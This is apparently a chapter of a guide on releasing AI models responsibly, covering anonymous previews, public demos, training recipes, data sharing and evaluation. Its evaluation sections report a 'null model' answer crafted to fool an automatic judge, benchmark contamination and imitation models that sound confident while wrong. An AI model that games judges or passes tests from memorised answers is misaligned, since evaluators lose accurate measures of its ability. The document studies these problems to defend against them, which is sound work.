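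The best-known of these previews began on 20 August 2026, when a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, another service for programmers. OpenCode offered it free for a week with almost no limit on use. In the seven days to 25 August, Ox Alpha processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, twice as many as the next most used model, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Yicai Global notes that this figure doesn't show how many people used the model or how often it completed their tasks. It is therefore better evidence of the servers' capacity than of the model's quality.

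On 26 August Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha was its model GLM-5.3-Flash. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face by the next day. Z.ai had previewed an early version of GLM-5 as Pony Alpha in February. An anonymous preview gives a developer opinions that its name hasn't influenced. But according to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, some users had guessed the maker before the announcement from how the model split text into tokens and from its near-identical answers.

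According to OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), the developer kept users' prompts and the model's answers but did not train on them. Many users may not have known this. Thousands of programmers sent in code, documents and live business data while a viral video claimed that the developer kept nothing, according to Le Recul's *Une IA anonyme a récolté le code de milliers de développeurs* (2026). Users also couldn't check the developer's reputation before trusting it, because they didn't know who it was.

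Under the version of OpenRouter's agreement dated three weeks after the preview began, users get free access "in consideration for the provision of your User Content". The developer sees a hashed identifier that links one user's messages without giving a name, and OpenRouter's contracts forbid developers from trying to work out who the user is. But users can still reveal their names in the messages themselves, for example by pasting in an email with their signature.

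A short notice beside the text box would help visitors more than a long agreement. It should cover what the team stores and for how long, who can read it, and whether the team may train on it or publish it. The team should ask about publication separately, because a visitor may be happy for a few researchers to read a conversation but not for the public to download it. The team needs to ask before it starts logging, since it usually can't contact anonymous visitors later. Arena runs software that removes personal details before it shares conversations, but such software can miss a detail that identifies someone only in context.

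### Handling reports and closing the demo

Visitors to the Alpaca demo could flag a bad answer within the demo. This is better than giving an email address, because the page can attach the whole conversation and the model version to the report. Before the demo opens, the team should choose someone to read the reports and give that person the authority to take the demo offline without calling a meeting.

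The need can arise quickly, as it did with Meta's Galactica, a family of six models for scientific work that launched with a public demo on 15 November 2022. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, promised in a tweet, quoted in news coverage reposted by Hasnain, that Galactica would take typed text and "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The models often made things up, and Snoswell and Burgess (2022) called the results "alarmingly plausible nonsense" in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*.

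*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that the team paused the demo on 17 November, thanked users for their feedback and said the models were still available to researchers. Snoswell and Burgess wrote at the end of the month that anyone could still use the code. The pause therefore ended casual use, but people with technical skills could carry on. LeCun, plainly annoyed, tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

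Galactica's demo exposed the model's failures very quickly. Because Meta had advertised a working tool, each failure counted against the product. Koala had similar faults, including stating false things confidently, but Geng and colleagues presented it as a research prototype and listed those faults in the announcement. That probably made visitors more forgiving, although far fewer people were watching a university project than a Meta launch.

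Alpaca's demo lasted about a week. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) dates its closure to 21 March. The team cited hosting costs and weak filters, and said the demo had mostly achieved its goal of presenting the research in an accessible way. Other researchers lost little when it closed, because the data and code stayed online.

Both teams closed their demos under pressure. A team can make the decision easier by writing down its conditions in advance:

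- a closing date, which the team can extend if the demo is still useful
- a spending limit
- a number of confirmed harmful answers per week that triggers a review
- a short list of events that trigger an immediate pause, such as a leak of visitors' conversations

A demo's closing date can conflict with plans to list the model on a leaderboard. Arena removes a newly launched model from its leaderboard if the developer doesn't keep the model's API available for at least 30 days.

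### What a demo cannot provide

Outsiders who test a demo don't have a fixed version to study, as with the hosted GPT models, because even a well-meaning host will repair things. Shortly after publishing GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai asked people who had already downloaded it to fetch a corrected chat template, according to the Hugging Face discussion *GLM-5.3-Flash*. One user there complained that the hosted model now filled its reasoning with line breaks, which hadn't happened when it was called Ox Alpha. The cause may have been a small bug in the hosting software, but the user could no longer test Ox Alpha as a separate model, so only saved answers could show what had changed. Someone who had downloaded the weights and both templates could have compared the two directly.

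Results from a demo are also hard to repeat. Most demos pick words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. If a model fails on a question 5% of the time, a visitor who asks it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the failure. Researchers solve this by asking each question hundreds of times with settings they control, which visitors to a public demo can rarely do.

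Visitors also cannot inspect the weights or fine-tune the model to test how easily its refusals can be removed. Good behavior in a demo is therefore poor evidence about what people could do with the model after downloading it.

The main argument for running a demo anyway is that it is the only part of a release the team can both monitor and withdraw. Taori and colleagues accepted that anyone could get around Alpaca's filter and watermark by training a similar model from the published recipe, or by using the weights if the team released them. They hoped their precautions would still set a good example for other developers.

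The argument is much stronger while the weights are still private. If the demo reveals problems, the team can retrain the model, or delay or withhold the weights. It can also offer monitored API access before allowing downloads. Ox Alpha's public preview lasted six days before Z.ai revealed what it was, which was long enough to test the servers but left little time to study misuse. Once people can download the weights, the demo's filters protect only those who keep using it, and the logs no longer include the people with the most reason to avoid them.

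## Publishing the training framework and data

People who want to check a team's work usually need more than a demo. They may want to run the same weights, repeat the evaluation or retrain the model. A release can make one of these possible without the others, so a team that calls its model "reproducible" should say which of these it means.

### What each kind of repetition requires

| Task | What an outsider needs |
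|---|---|
| Run the same weights | The weights, the tokenizer, code for the architecture, the prompt format, the settings for picking words, the library versions |
| Score the weights again | Everything above, plus the questions, the scoring code or the instructions to the judges, and ideally the original answers |
| Train the model again | The base model, the final training data and its order, the training code, the hyperparameters, the random seeds, the library versions, and logs and checkpoints to compare against |

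Hyperparameters are settings the team chooses before training, such as the batch size (how many examples the model sees before each change to its weights) and the learning rate (how large each change is). Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the team saves partway through.

A small omission can change the results when someone else runs the same weights. According to Koala's documentation, reposted on Hugging Face, the model needs a fixed opening phrase before every conversation and a label before each user message. Someone who loads the weights into another program and types a bare question isn't testing the model as the team trained it. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem within their own project when the tool that converted Apertus 1.5 for evaluation silently dropped a setting for how the model tracks word positions. As a result, the converted checkpoints scored worse than the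 originals.

Limited memory can also force a tester to store the model's weights less precisely. According to LMSYS's *FastChat*, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna needs around 28 gigabytes of graphics memory. Storing each weight in 8 bits roughly halves this, so the model fits on a 16-gigabyte card, but its answers get slightly worse. Testers who use 8-bit weights should report this.

Training a model again rarely produces identical weights. Different processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these tiny differences grow over thousands of steps. A more realistic aim is a model that does about as well as the original on the same tests. Logs and checkpoints let an outsider compare the new run with the original early and catch a mistake before paying for the rest of the training.

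### The Alpaca, Koala and Vicuna recipes

All three teams fine-tuned LLaMA on a single machine with eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) of the time.

| | Alpaca | Koala | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 billion | 13 billion | 13 billion |
| Training data | 52,000 instructions with answers | About 470,000 examples from seven sources | About 70,000 conversations |
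| Time on eight A100s | 3 hours | 6 hours | One day |
| GPU-hours | 24 | 48 | About 192 |
| Training cost | Under $100 | Under $100 | About $300 |
| Is the data public? | Yes | All but the ShareGPT part | No |

Taori and colleagues built Alpaca's data from 175 instructions and answers written by people. They gave text-davinci-003 some of these as examples and asked it for more, using a simplified version of an earlier method called self-instruct. The data cost up to $500 to make, far more than the training, so publishing it spared others most of the expense of repeating the work. Publishing the data also removed a source of variation, because a hosted model may write different examples when the process is repeated.

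The dollar figures are hard to compare because they depend on how the machines were rented. Geng and colleagues based Koala's figure on preemptible machines, which a cloud company rents out cheaply because it can take them back at any time. The Vicuna Team used similar machines and reports that they cut the cost of training its larger model from around $1,000 to $300. A release should therefore state the GPU-hours and type of GPU as well as the price.

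None of these figures includes training the base model. The Vicuna Team lists 135,000 GPU-hours for training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, about 2,800 times what Koala's fine-tuning took. An outsider could afford to repeat the university groups' fine-tuning, but probably not Meta's training of LLaMA.

### EasyLM and FastChat

EasyLM, the Koala team's training framework, uses JAX, a library for fast numerical computing. It is mainly used to split a model's weights and training data across many processors, so that people can train models too large for a single processor. According to Ecosyste.ms' *EasyLM*, it can scale to hundreds of processors and supports the first three generations of LLaMA. It comes with a file that sets up the required libraries on a GPU machine and a script that does the same on Google's TPUs.

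People have also used EasyLM to train OpenLLaMA, a reproduction of LLaMA under a permissive licence. Someone who wanted a Koala-like model not bound by Meta's licence could fine-tune OpenLLaMA with the same code.

The weak point is maintenance. Xinyang Geng made 189 of the repository's 216 recorded changes, according to Ecosyste.ms. The changes stopped in August 2024, and nobody has been adapting the code to newer libraries and drivers since. A team that expects to move on should record exact library versions and, if possible, publish a container, which packages the code with most of the software it needs.

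FastChat does a similar job for Vicuna using PyTorch, a more widely used library. The Vicuna Team adapted Alpaca's training code to handle multi-turn conversations. During training, the program scores the model only on the chatbot's replies, so the model learns to answer the user rather than imitate them. The team also raised the maximum example length from 512 to 2,048 tokens.

FastChat's serving code consists of a web server that shows the page to visitors, "workers" that run the models, and a controller that passes each request to a suitable worker. LMSYS used this code to run Chatbot Arena, where it handled more than 6 million requests for over 50 models.

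LMSYS also publishes the full command for fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The command uses four GPUs. Each processes 2 examples at a time and does this 16 times before the program updates the weights, so the batch size is 4 × 2 × 16 = 128, which matches the published hyperparameters. Switching to eight GPUs without changing the other settings doubles the batch size to 256, which no longer matches the recipe.

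The command doesn't reproduce the original Vicuna. It starts from Llama 2, and the accompanying text describes about 125,000 conversations, whereas the March 2023 announcement gave a figure of 70,000. Reproducing the original requires the code from that time. GitHub keeps old versions of a repository, but unless the team marks which version produced which model, outsiders will have to guess from the dates.

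### How much of Koala an outsider can repeat

In April 2023, an outsider could run Koala and partly repeat its evaluation, but could train only an approximation of it. This is still broadly true, although Koala is now easier to run and its evaluation is harder to repeat.

People no longer need the weight diff, a separate copy of LLaMA and EasyLM to run Koala, because the merged copy on Hugging Face comes in formats that common programs read. They still need the right prompt format. They should also note which version they have, because the original team's Hugging Face page lists two diffs for the 13-billion-parameter model.

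Outsiders can run the published test queries on Koala again and recruit new people to judge the answers. They can't recreate the comparison with ChatGPT, because OpenAI has since changed the hosted service. The comparison with Alpaca is easier to recreate, because anyone can retrain Alpaca from its published data.

Retraining Koala is the hard part. Geng and colleagues described their sources in some detail:

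| Source | Approximate size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 30,000, filtered from 60,000 | Conversations that ChatGPT users had shared |
| HC3 | 87,000 | Human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions |
| Open Instruction Generalist | 30,000 | School maths, songs made from poems, and dialogue from books and plays |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | Instructions with answers from text-davinci-003 |
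| Anthropic HH | 160,000 | Pairs of chatbot replies, with the one people preferred |
| WebGPT | 20,000 | Pairs of answers to a question, with ratings |
| OpenAI summarization | 93,000 | Pairs of summaries, with the one people preferred |

Only the ShareGPT conversations are missing, so an outsider can obtain about 94% of the examples. But the missing 6% probably mattered more than its size suggests. Geng and colleagues trained another version on ShareGPT and HC3 alone, and raters slightly preferred it to the version trained on all the data, though the difference may have been due to chance. HC3 contains only single questions with answers, so all the longer conversations that version was trained on came from ShareGPT.

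Outsiders can't collect the conversations again because ShareGPT has shut down the interface people used to collect them. The closest substitute is a collection that someone else has already made. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes one that began with about 52,000 conversations and grew to 90,000. Users can download it after sharing their contact details and accepting some conditions. An outsider could then filter it as the Koala team did, by removing repeated user queries and conversations not in English. The result might be a good approximation of the original 30,000 conversations, but nobody outside the team could check how closely it matches them.

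The Koala team could have fixed this by publishing a hash of each original conversation instead of its text. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text and that changes if the text does. An outsider could use the list of hashes to check how many of the original conversations were in the substitute. Anyone who already had a copy of a conversation could also confirm that the team had used it, but the list would reveal far less than the text itself.

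Other gaps are smaller. For the datasets with paired answers, the team added a marker telling the model whether an answer was a good or a bad example, and always used the positive marker in testing. An outsider needs the marker's exact wording to repeat the training. The announcement gives the hardware and the number of passes over the data (two), but not the learning rate or batch size, so anyone repeating the work has to search the code for them. The European Open Source AI Index found the code scattered across several repositories without systematic documentation, and found no model card or datasheet, the standard documents describing a model and its data.

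### OLMo, Instella and Apertus 1.5

Even if the Koala team had published everything it had, outsiders could have repeated only the fine-tuning, because Meta didn't release LLaMA's training data. Some developers now publish the whole training process.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an influential early example. The paper *OLMo* (2024) describes releasing the weights, the training and evaluation code, the logs and hundreds of checkpoints under Apache 2.0. The team also published the training data, Dolma, which has about 3 trillion tokens from seven sources, and the code that assembled it.

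The team shuffled the examples in the same way for every run, and outsiders can work out which text was in each batch. A researcher can find when the model was trained on a particular passage and compare the checkpoints from before and after. This isn't possible with only the final weights, or with the data if its order is unknown.

The OLMo team also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on two clusters, one with AMD processors and one with Nvidia's. The batch sizes differed slightly, but by 2 trillion tokens the two models performed almost identically on the team's tests. This is good evidence that retraining can produce an equivalent model, but weaker evidence that an outsider would succeed, because the same people ran both clusters and could fix problems as they came up.

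An apparent error in the paper also shows why the code is necessary. The paper lists the larger model's hidden dimension, the number of values that represent each token inside the model, as 4,086. The model has to divide these values equally among 32 attention heads, and 4,086 isn't divisible by 32, so the intended figure is almost certainly 4,096. Without the configuration file, a reader would have to work this out.

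Other organisations can use such a release to build their own models, as AMD did with Instella. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instella*, adapted OLMo's training code and used its tokenizer to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 128 AMD processors. Most of the 4.07 trillion tokens in the first stage came from public collections that included a later version of Dolma. The team could start from working code and data that someone else had cleaned, although they weren't trying to repeat OLMo.

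For the second stage, Liu and colleagues trained on 58 billion tokens three times, with different random seeds, and merged the three sets of weights. Anyone repeating this needs to do all three runs. The data included 28.5 million tokens of new maths problems. To make them, the team had Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, write a small program to solve each problem in an existing set, then changed the numbers and ran the program to get the new answers. Others can rerun this step because the Qwen weights are fixed and downloadable, unlike those of text-davinci-003, the model used for Alpaca.

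Apertus 1.5, the Swiss model released in October 2026, is much larger, with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues published the training and evaluation code, the data preparation scripts and a list giving the version and licence of every dataset. They also published the data from later training stages, including the instruction examples and the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each of these stages has a separate checkpoint, so researchers can see what it changed.

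The models and the checkpoints from individual stages share a gated download, which records users' agreement to the use policy and lets the team send them updates. The gate is a minor inconvenience for someone trying to repeat the work, much less serious than Koala's missing conversations. The code and data lists are not gated. The team withheld all of its criteria for manual misuse testing because it thought they could help someone planning harm.

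Few outsiders could afford to repeat the whole process. The main training stages took about 225,000 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 1.5 million for the larger. Repeating one stage from a checkpoint is more practical, but continuing a run exactly also requires the optimizer state. This consists of running averages that the training program keeps for each weight. Saving it raises the size of a checkpoint for the 70-billion-parameter model from 132 gigabytes to about 1.2 terabytes. The team kept the full state only at the boundaries between phases, a sensible compromise for other large projects too.

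Xu and colleagues are unusually frank about their problems, many of which concerned record-keeping. They threw away the first run of the smaller model partly because it had trained without some of its English, maths and code data. The files were spread across several people's personal directories with no complete list, and the launch scripts had found only some of them. Later, an automatic clean-up deleted part of the prepared data, which the team rebuilt from its scripts. The team froze the list of datasets before each stage, since adding one midway would have changed the data order and made the program repeat or skip documents without warning.

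A complete list of files and a working preparation script are therefore useful to the team itself, well before outsiders ask for them. Early testing by people outside the team also helps. A month before Apertus 1.5 came out, about 50 people from 15 organisations tested it, and one group found that a faulty configuration file let the model keep generating text after calling a tool and invent the tool's result.

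### How often papers release enough

Koala is better documented than most models that researchers publish. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) looked at what a librarian or researcher could establish from public records about small models and models made from other models. They collected details of 191,375 Hugging Face repositories in May 2026 and matched them with 2,214 papers.

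The researchers scored each paper on its evidence about the upstream model (the one the new model came from), what its team had released, and whether anything directly connected the paper to the released files. They used a language model to find possible evidence in the papers and fixed rules to assign the scores. One researcher then checked samples by hand.

| Evidence in the public record | Papers | Share |
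|---|---|---|
| At least one useful sign of any kind | 2,008 | 90.7% |
| The upstream model's family, and at least some code, scripts or a recipe | 401 | 18.1% |
| The family, a direct link, and at least one file such as a checkpoint, adapter or dataset | 136 | 6.1% |
| The family, a direct link, and several kinds of file or a full recipe | 50 | 2.3% |

Lu and colleagues call the 6.1% "high-curatability" records and use the 2.3% as candidates for long-term preservation. Missing files were the biggest obstacle after the 18.1% level. Of the 401 papers at that level, 265 came with code or a recipe but no checkpoint, data or other file that would let a reader go further.

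The share of models an outsider could train again is probably below 18%, and perhaps well below. Lu and colleagues looked for evidence of a release and didn't run any of the code. Their standard for the upstream model is also fairly loose, because knowing that a model came from the Llama family isn't enough to rebuild it. When they checked 200 papers by hand, only 28% gave clear evidence of a single main source.

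The percentages may also understate how much was released. The sample includes papers that only evaluated or deployed a model and so may have had no new weights to publish, and the method could miss files on a project's own website. The percentages are best read as a measure of how much a stranger can find without contacting anyone.

The top level doesn't require the training data either. Koala wasn't eligible for the sample because it had no paper, but it names its base model and has public code, weights and test queries. It would probably have reached the top level, as 2.3% of the sample did, yet outsiders still can't retrain it. Developers who want others to be able to retrain their model need a stricter standard.

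Lu and colleagues suggest a record for every model that would take a few minutes to fill in. It would list the kind of model, the form of its files, how the repository relates to the paper, how the model relates to its source, how good the evidence for that is, and which files are available on what terms. Search results currently mix the official Koala diff with merged copies that other people have uploaded, and the record would distinguish them.

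### Privacy and copyright

Teams often have good reasons to withhold data. A ShareGPT conversation could include a medical question, a client's name or a chapter of someone else's book. A person who shared a conversation with a friend may not have expected it to end up in a permanent dataset, and the team may have no right to republish the text.

This is a strong argument against posting the raw ShareGPT conversations. It doesn't justify withholding the counts, hashes, filtering code or hyperparameters, which contain nobody's messages. (Whether a detailed recipe helps people misuse models is a separate question.)

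Keeping the data private also doesn't fully protect people, because a model can memorise passages and repeat them to anyone who has the weights. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk with Goldfish loss, which skips a random selection of tokens when scoring the model's predictions during training. The model is never trained to predict every token in a passage, so it is less likely to repeat one word for word. Teams that release weights should consider something similar whether or not they release the data. When the data is secret, the people in the conversations also can't find out that a team used their words and ask it to stop.

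LMSYS won't release Vicuna's ShareGPT data, but it provides its cleaning instructions and dummy conversations in the same format. Outsiders can use these to confirm that the code runs, but not to test claims about the model. LMSYS did publish large sets of conversations from its own site, where it could tell visitors how it might use their messages.

Controlled access allows much more. Hugging Face's *sharetrawl* collects conversations that people had published from ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants. Its maintainers approve requests by hand, for research only, and users must agree not to try to identify anyone. An approved user could still break the agreement or lose the files, and the people in the conversations have no say in who gets approved. But the arrangement allows substantial research and keeps the data from casual browsers. It would have suited Koala's 30,000 conversations if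 the team had been willing to keep handling requests for years.

A team can also remove personal details from the data. If it trains on the original text and removes them only for publication, the published data will differ from the training data. Xu and colleagues avoided this by removing personal information before training. Automatic removal will miss some details, so a team still needs a way for people to report them.

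The most complete solution is to train only on data that others can also obtain, as the Apertus team did. Outsiders can use the list of versions to download most of that data from its original publishers, so the team doesn't have to republish it. However, some of the image collections are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who repeats the training later will probably find some images missing.

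How much data this approach removes depends on how it treats sites whose crawling rules are unknown. For one large set of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues could have kept only sites whose crawling rules they had on record, which would have removed roughly 96% of the data. Instead, they excluded only sites known to have opted out, which removed about 2%. The second rule makes a large model feasible, but it assumes permission from every site not known to have opted out, and not every site owner would agree with that.

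Honouring opt-outs retroactively, as Apertus does, is considerate but conflicts with repeating the training exactly. Someone rebuilding the data in 2028 would have to choose between the pages the model was trained on and the smaller set whose owners still allow their use. Retraining on the smaller set seems better, provided they publish a list of the removed pages so that others can judge whether the difference affects the result.

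## Publishing the evaluation queries

Teams usually announce a new model by comparing it with a better-known one. Few readers can retrain the model to check the comparison, but if the team publishes its questions, many can put them to the model and see whether they agree. To interpret the score, they also need to know how the team chose the questions, who judged the answers and how much of the result could be due to chance.

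### How the Koala team built and used its test set

Geng and colleagues built and used their test set roughly like this:

1. They collected real queries that people had posted online.
2. They removed any query with a BLEU score above 20% against any example in Koala's training data.
3. They removed coding and non-English queries, because their raters couldn't reliably judge the answers. The final set has 180 queries.
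4. They put each query to two models and showed both answers, without the models' names, to raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. About 100 raters took part.
5. The rater chose the better answer, or called them equal, on quality and correctness.

BLEU measures the overlap between two texts and was originally designed for judging machine translation. It uses the shares of the first text's single words and runs of two, three and four words that also appear in the second text (p₁ to p₄). The score is the fourth root of p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, with a penalty if the first text is shorter than the second.

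Suppose the training data contains "write a short poem about my grandmother's garden in spring", and a test query has "kitchen" in place of "garden". The shares of the query's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7. Their product is 1/4, and its fourth root gives a score of 71%, so the team would remove the query. The filter catches near-copies like this but misses rewordings. For example, "compose some verses on Gran's flower beds" is a request for nearly the same poem but scores zero. The team also checked queries only against Koala's own training data, not the text Meta had used to train LLaMA.

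The published queries are fairly rough. Some begin with a stray page counter, one maths problem leaves out a number needed to solve it, and a pasted student assignment includes the group members' first names. A team should remove the names but can keep the confusing questions, since real users ask those too. The copy on Hugging Face is under Apache 2.0, but its short description doesn't state whether the people who wrote the queries agreed to this release.

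### The results and the margin of error

| Comparison | Queries | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and text-davinci-003 | From the self-instruct test set | Alpaca's five student authors | 90 wins to 89 |
| Koala and Alpaca | 180 used by the Alpaca team | Crowd workers | About equal |
| Koala and Alpaca | Koala's 180 | Crowd workers | Koala better in nearly half, better or equal in 70% |

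Geng and colleagues acknowledged that Koala did better on the queries that resembled its own training data, but argued that these queries were also closer to what people would ask an assistant. Reporting results on both sets of queries was good practice, because a reader who saw only the results on the queries resembling Koala's training data would overestimate its lead.

With *n* queries and a win rate of *p*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a 50% win rate:

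| Queries | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 80 (the Vicuna set) | 11 |
| 180 (the Koala set) | 7 |
| 384 | 5 |
| 805 (AlpacaEval, described below) | 3.5 |

Alpaca won 50.3% of its 179 decided comparisons, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 58%. Taori and colleagues called the two models' performance "very similar", but the result is also consistent with a moderate gap in either direction. The same team and one new colleague later ran a larger test for *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). Crowd workers judged Alpaca against text-davinci-003 on 805 queries, and Alpaca won only 40.7%. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference, but both the queries and the judges had changed, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

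Two models can each at least tie with the other on more than half of the queries. If two equally good models tie on 20% of queries, for example, each wins 40% and at least ties on 60%. Geng and colleagues reported that Koala at least tied with ChatGPT in over half of cases, but raters could still have preferred ChatGPT overall. The evidence for Koala's lead over Alpaca on the Koala queries is stronger, since Koala won about 62% of the comparisons that weren't ties, with an interval of roughly 54% to 70%.

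Hiring more raters doesn't shrink this margin much. It makes the verdict on each query more reliable, but there are still only 180 queries, and a different model might have done better on another 180.

### What the raters were measuring

Less than two months later, all seven members of the Koala team and one more colleague published a much less optimistic study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023). They asked whether training on ChatGPT's answers makes a small model as capable as ChatGPT or only makes it sound similar.

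They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, chosen with the same 20% BLEU filter. The workers rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

The researchers also gave the models standard tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the scores were:

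| Training | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA without fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| Fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of queries | 10 | 15 |
| Fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. General imitation made the models worse at recalling facts, even though the raters thought the models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Adding more imitation data barely changed the ratings, but starting from a larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores.

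Gudibande and colleagues traced the difference to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training did so 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation training did so 81%. A second ChatGPT answer was also a list 83% of the time. With imitation training, the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine learning method in a neat list of confident statements that were all wrong, and a rater would have needed to know the subject to notice the errors.

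Some of the drop on Natural Questions may be due to format, because the test requires an exact short answer and a model trained to chat may give the right answer within a paragraph. But format can't explain why the models also failed to improve on multiple-choice and programming tests. The ratings did reflect real improvements, since the imitation models followed instructions far better than LLaMA and produced less toxic text, but they weren't good evidence of knowledge.

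When the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Agreement between human and model judges is weak evidence that either is right, because the same features of an answer can sway both. A team that publishes a preference score should also publish results on questions with checkable answers, and ask experts to judge answers in specialised fields.

### From Koala's queries to AlpacaEval

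Koala's queries had much more influence as part of a larger test than on their own. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues combined 156 of them with 80 from Vicuna, 252 from self-instruct, 188 from Open Assistant and 129 from Anthropic. These 805 queries became the test set for AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard on which a model judges the responses.

The Alpaca demo's logs were a better source of realistic queries, but the demo's terms didn't allow the team to publish them. The team used 200 of these queries privately. Across eleven systems, win rates on the private and public queries were strongly correlated (r² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A high correlation is easier to get when systems differ widely, and these ranged from plain LLaMA to GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that the public set can distinguish two systems of similar quality. Comparing results on private and public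 queries is still a useful way to learn from logs that a team can't release.

Cost was the main reason to replace human judges. Having people compare one model with the reference on all 805 queries cost $242, while model judges would have cost about $10. The model judges agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human.

But developers could exploit a model judge's biases in ways that had mattered less in a one-off study. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the same GPT-4 model for concise, normal or detailed answers. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. To correct for this, they fitted a formula to past judgements:

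probability of winning = logistic(model difference + length effect + question effect)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The length effect levels off as the difference in length grows. Setting the length effect to zero in the fitted formula predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. This narrowed the range of win rates for the same GPT-4 model to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

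Across 38 models, the corrected ranking also agreed better with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. The improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Correcting for one bias left others to exploit. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every query. Its win rate on the length-controlled version was 86.5%. The answer was designed to fool the judge, so this figure isn't a typical error rate, but anyone who read a few of the answers would have spotted the problem immediately. Publishing the answers along with the score is an easy way to protect against this.

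More recent judges have biases too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that they favour an answer because of its position or length, or because they wrote it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. A single correction won't suit every judge, so a team should name the exact model it used. It should also show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and avoid using a model to judge its own answers.

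### When test questions enter training data

Once a test set is public, copies spread to the sources developers use for training data. A later model may then memorise the answers, a problem called contamination. Koala's queries have no answer key, but a developer could still train on a stronger model's answers to those queries.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models by giving them a few solved examples and one question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote other questions from the same test, along with the correct answers, even though those questions weren't in the input. The paper counted a question as leaked only if the whole question and reference answer matched. It then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests with every leaked question marked wrong.

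| Base model | Leaked HumanEval problems (programming) | Leaked OpenBookQA questions (science) | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 74% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96% | 85% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE dropped from first to last. It even reproduced a typo in a HumanEval task description, which is hard to explain except by training on a copy. The adjusted score is deliberately strict, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. The leak count can also be too low. ERNIE's count was only 6% on HumanEval+, which has the same programming problems, probably because a match there required a different reference solution.

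Memorised test questions are a serious problem for teams that fine-tune other people's models. A team could keep the questions out of its own training data and still start with a base model that had memorised them. The team should also test the base model and report how much fine-tuning changed the score.

Contamination usually has a smaller effect than it did on ERNIE. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found 13.8% contaminated. They estimated that this added 3 to 5.4 percentage points to accuracy, depending on the subject. That is still enough to change the ranking of models with close scores.

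Programming tests built from public code are especially likely to leak into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks. For one task, Gemini could do this from the identification number alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to do the same.

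### Private parts, marker strings and refreshed questions

| Remedy | How it works | What outsiders can still check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private part | The team publishes some questions and keeps others | The public part, and whether the two scores differ | Outsiders must trust whoever holds the private part |
| Marker string | Each file contains a unique code, and developers exclude documents that contain it | Everything | It depends on developers' cooperation and on copies keeping the code |
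| Refreshed questions | The team regularly replaces or alters the questions | Every past version | It costs more, and scores from different versions are hard to compare |

Marker strings, also called canary strings, are the easiest safeguard to add. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, researchers introduced them in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. A team that takes no other precautions should at least add one, but someone who pastes a question into a forum will probably leave the string out. Password-protecting the file, which OpenAI also recommends, stops automatic collection with almost no inconvenience to human readers.

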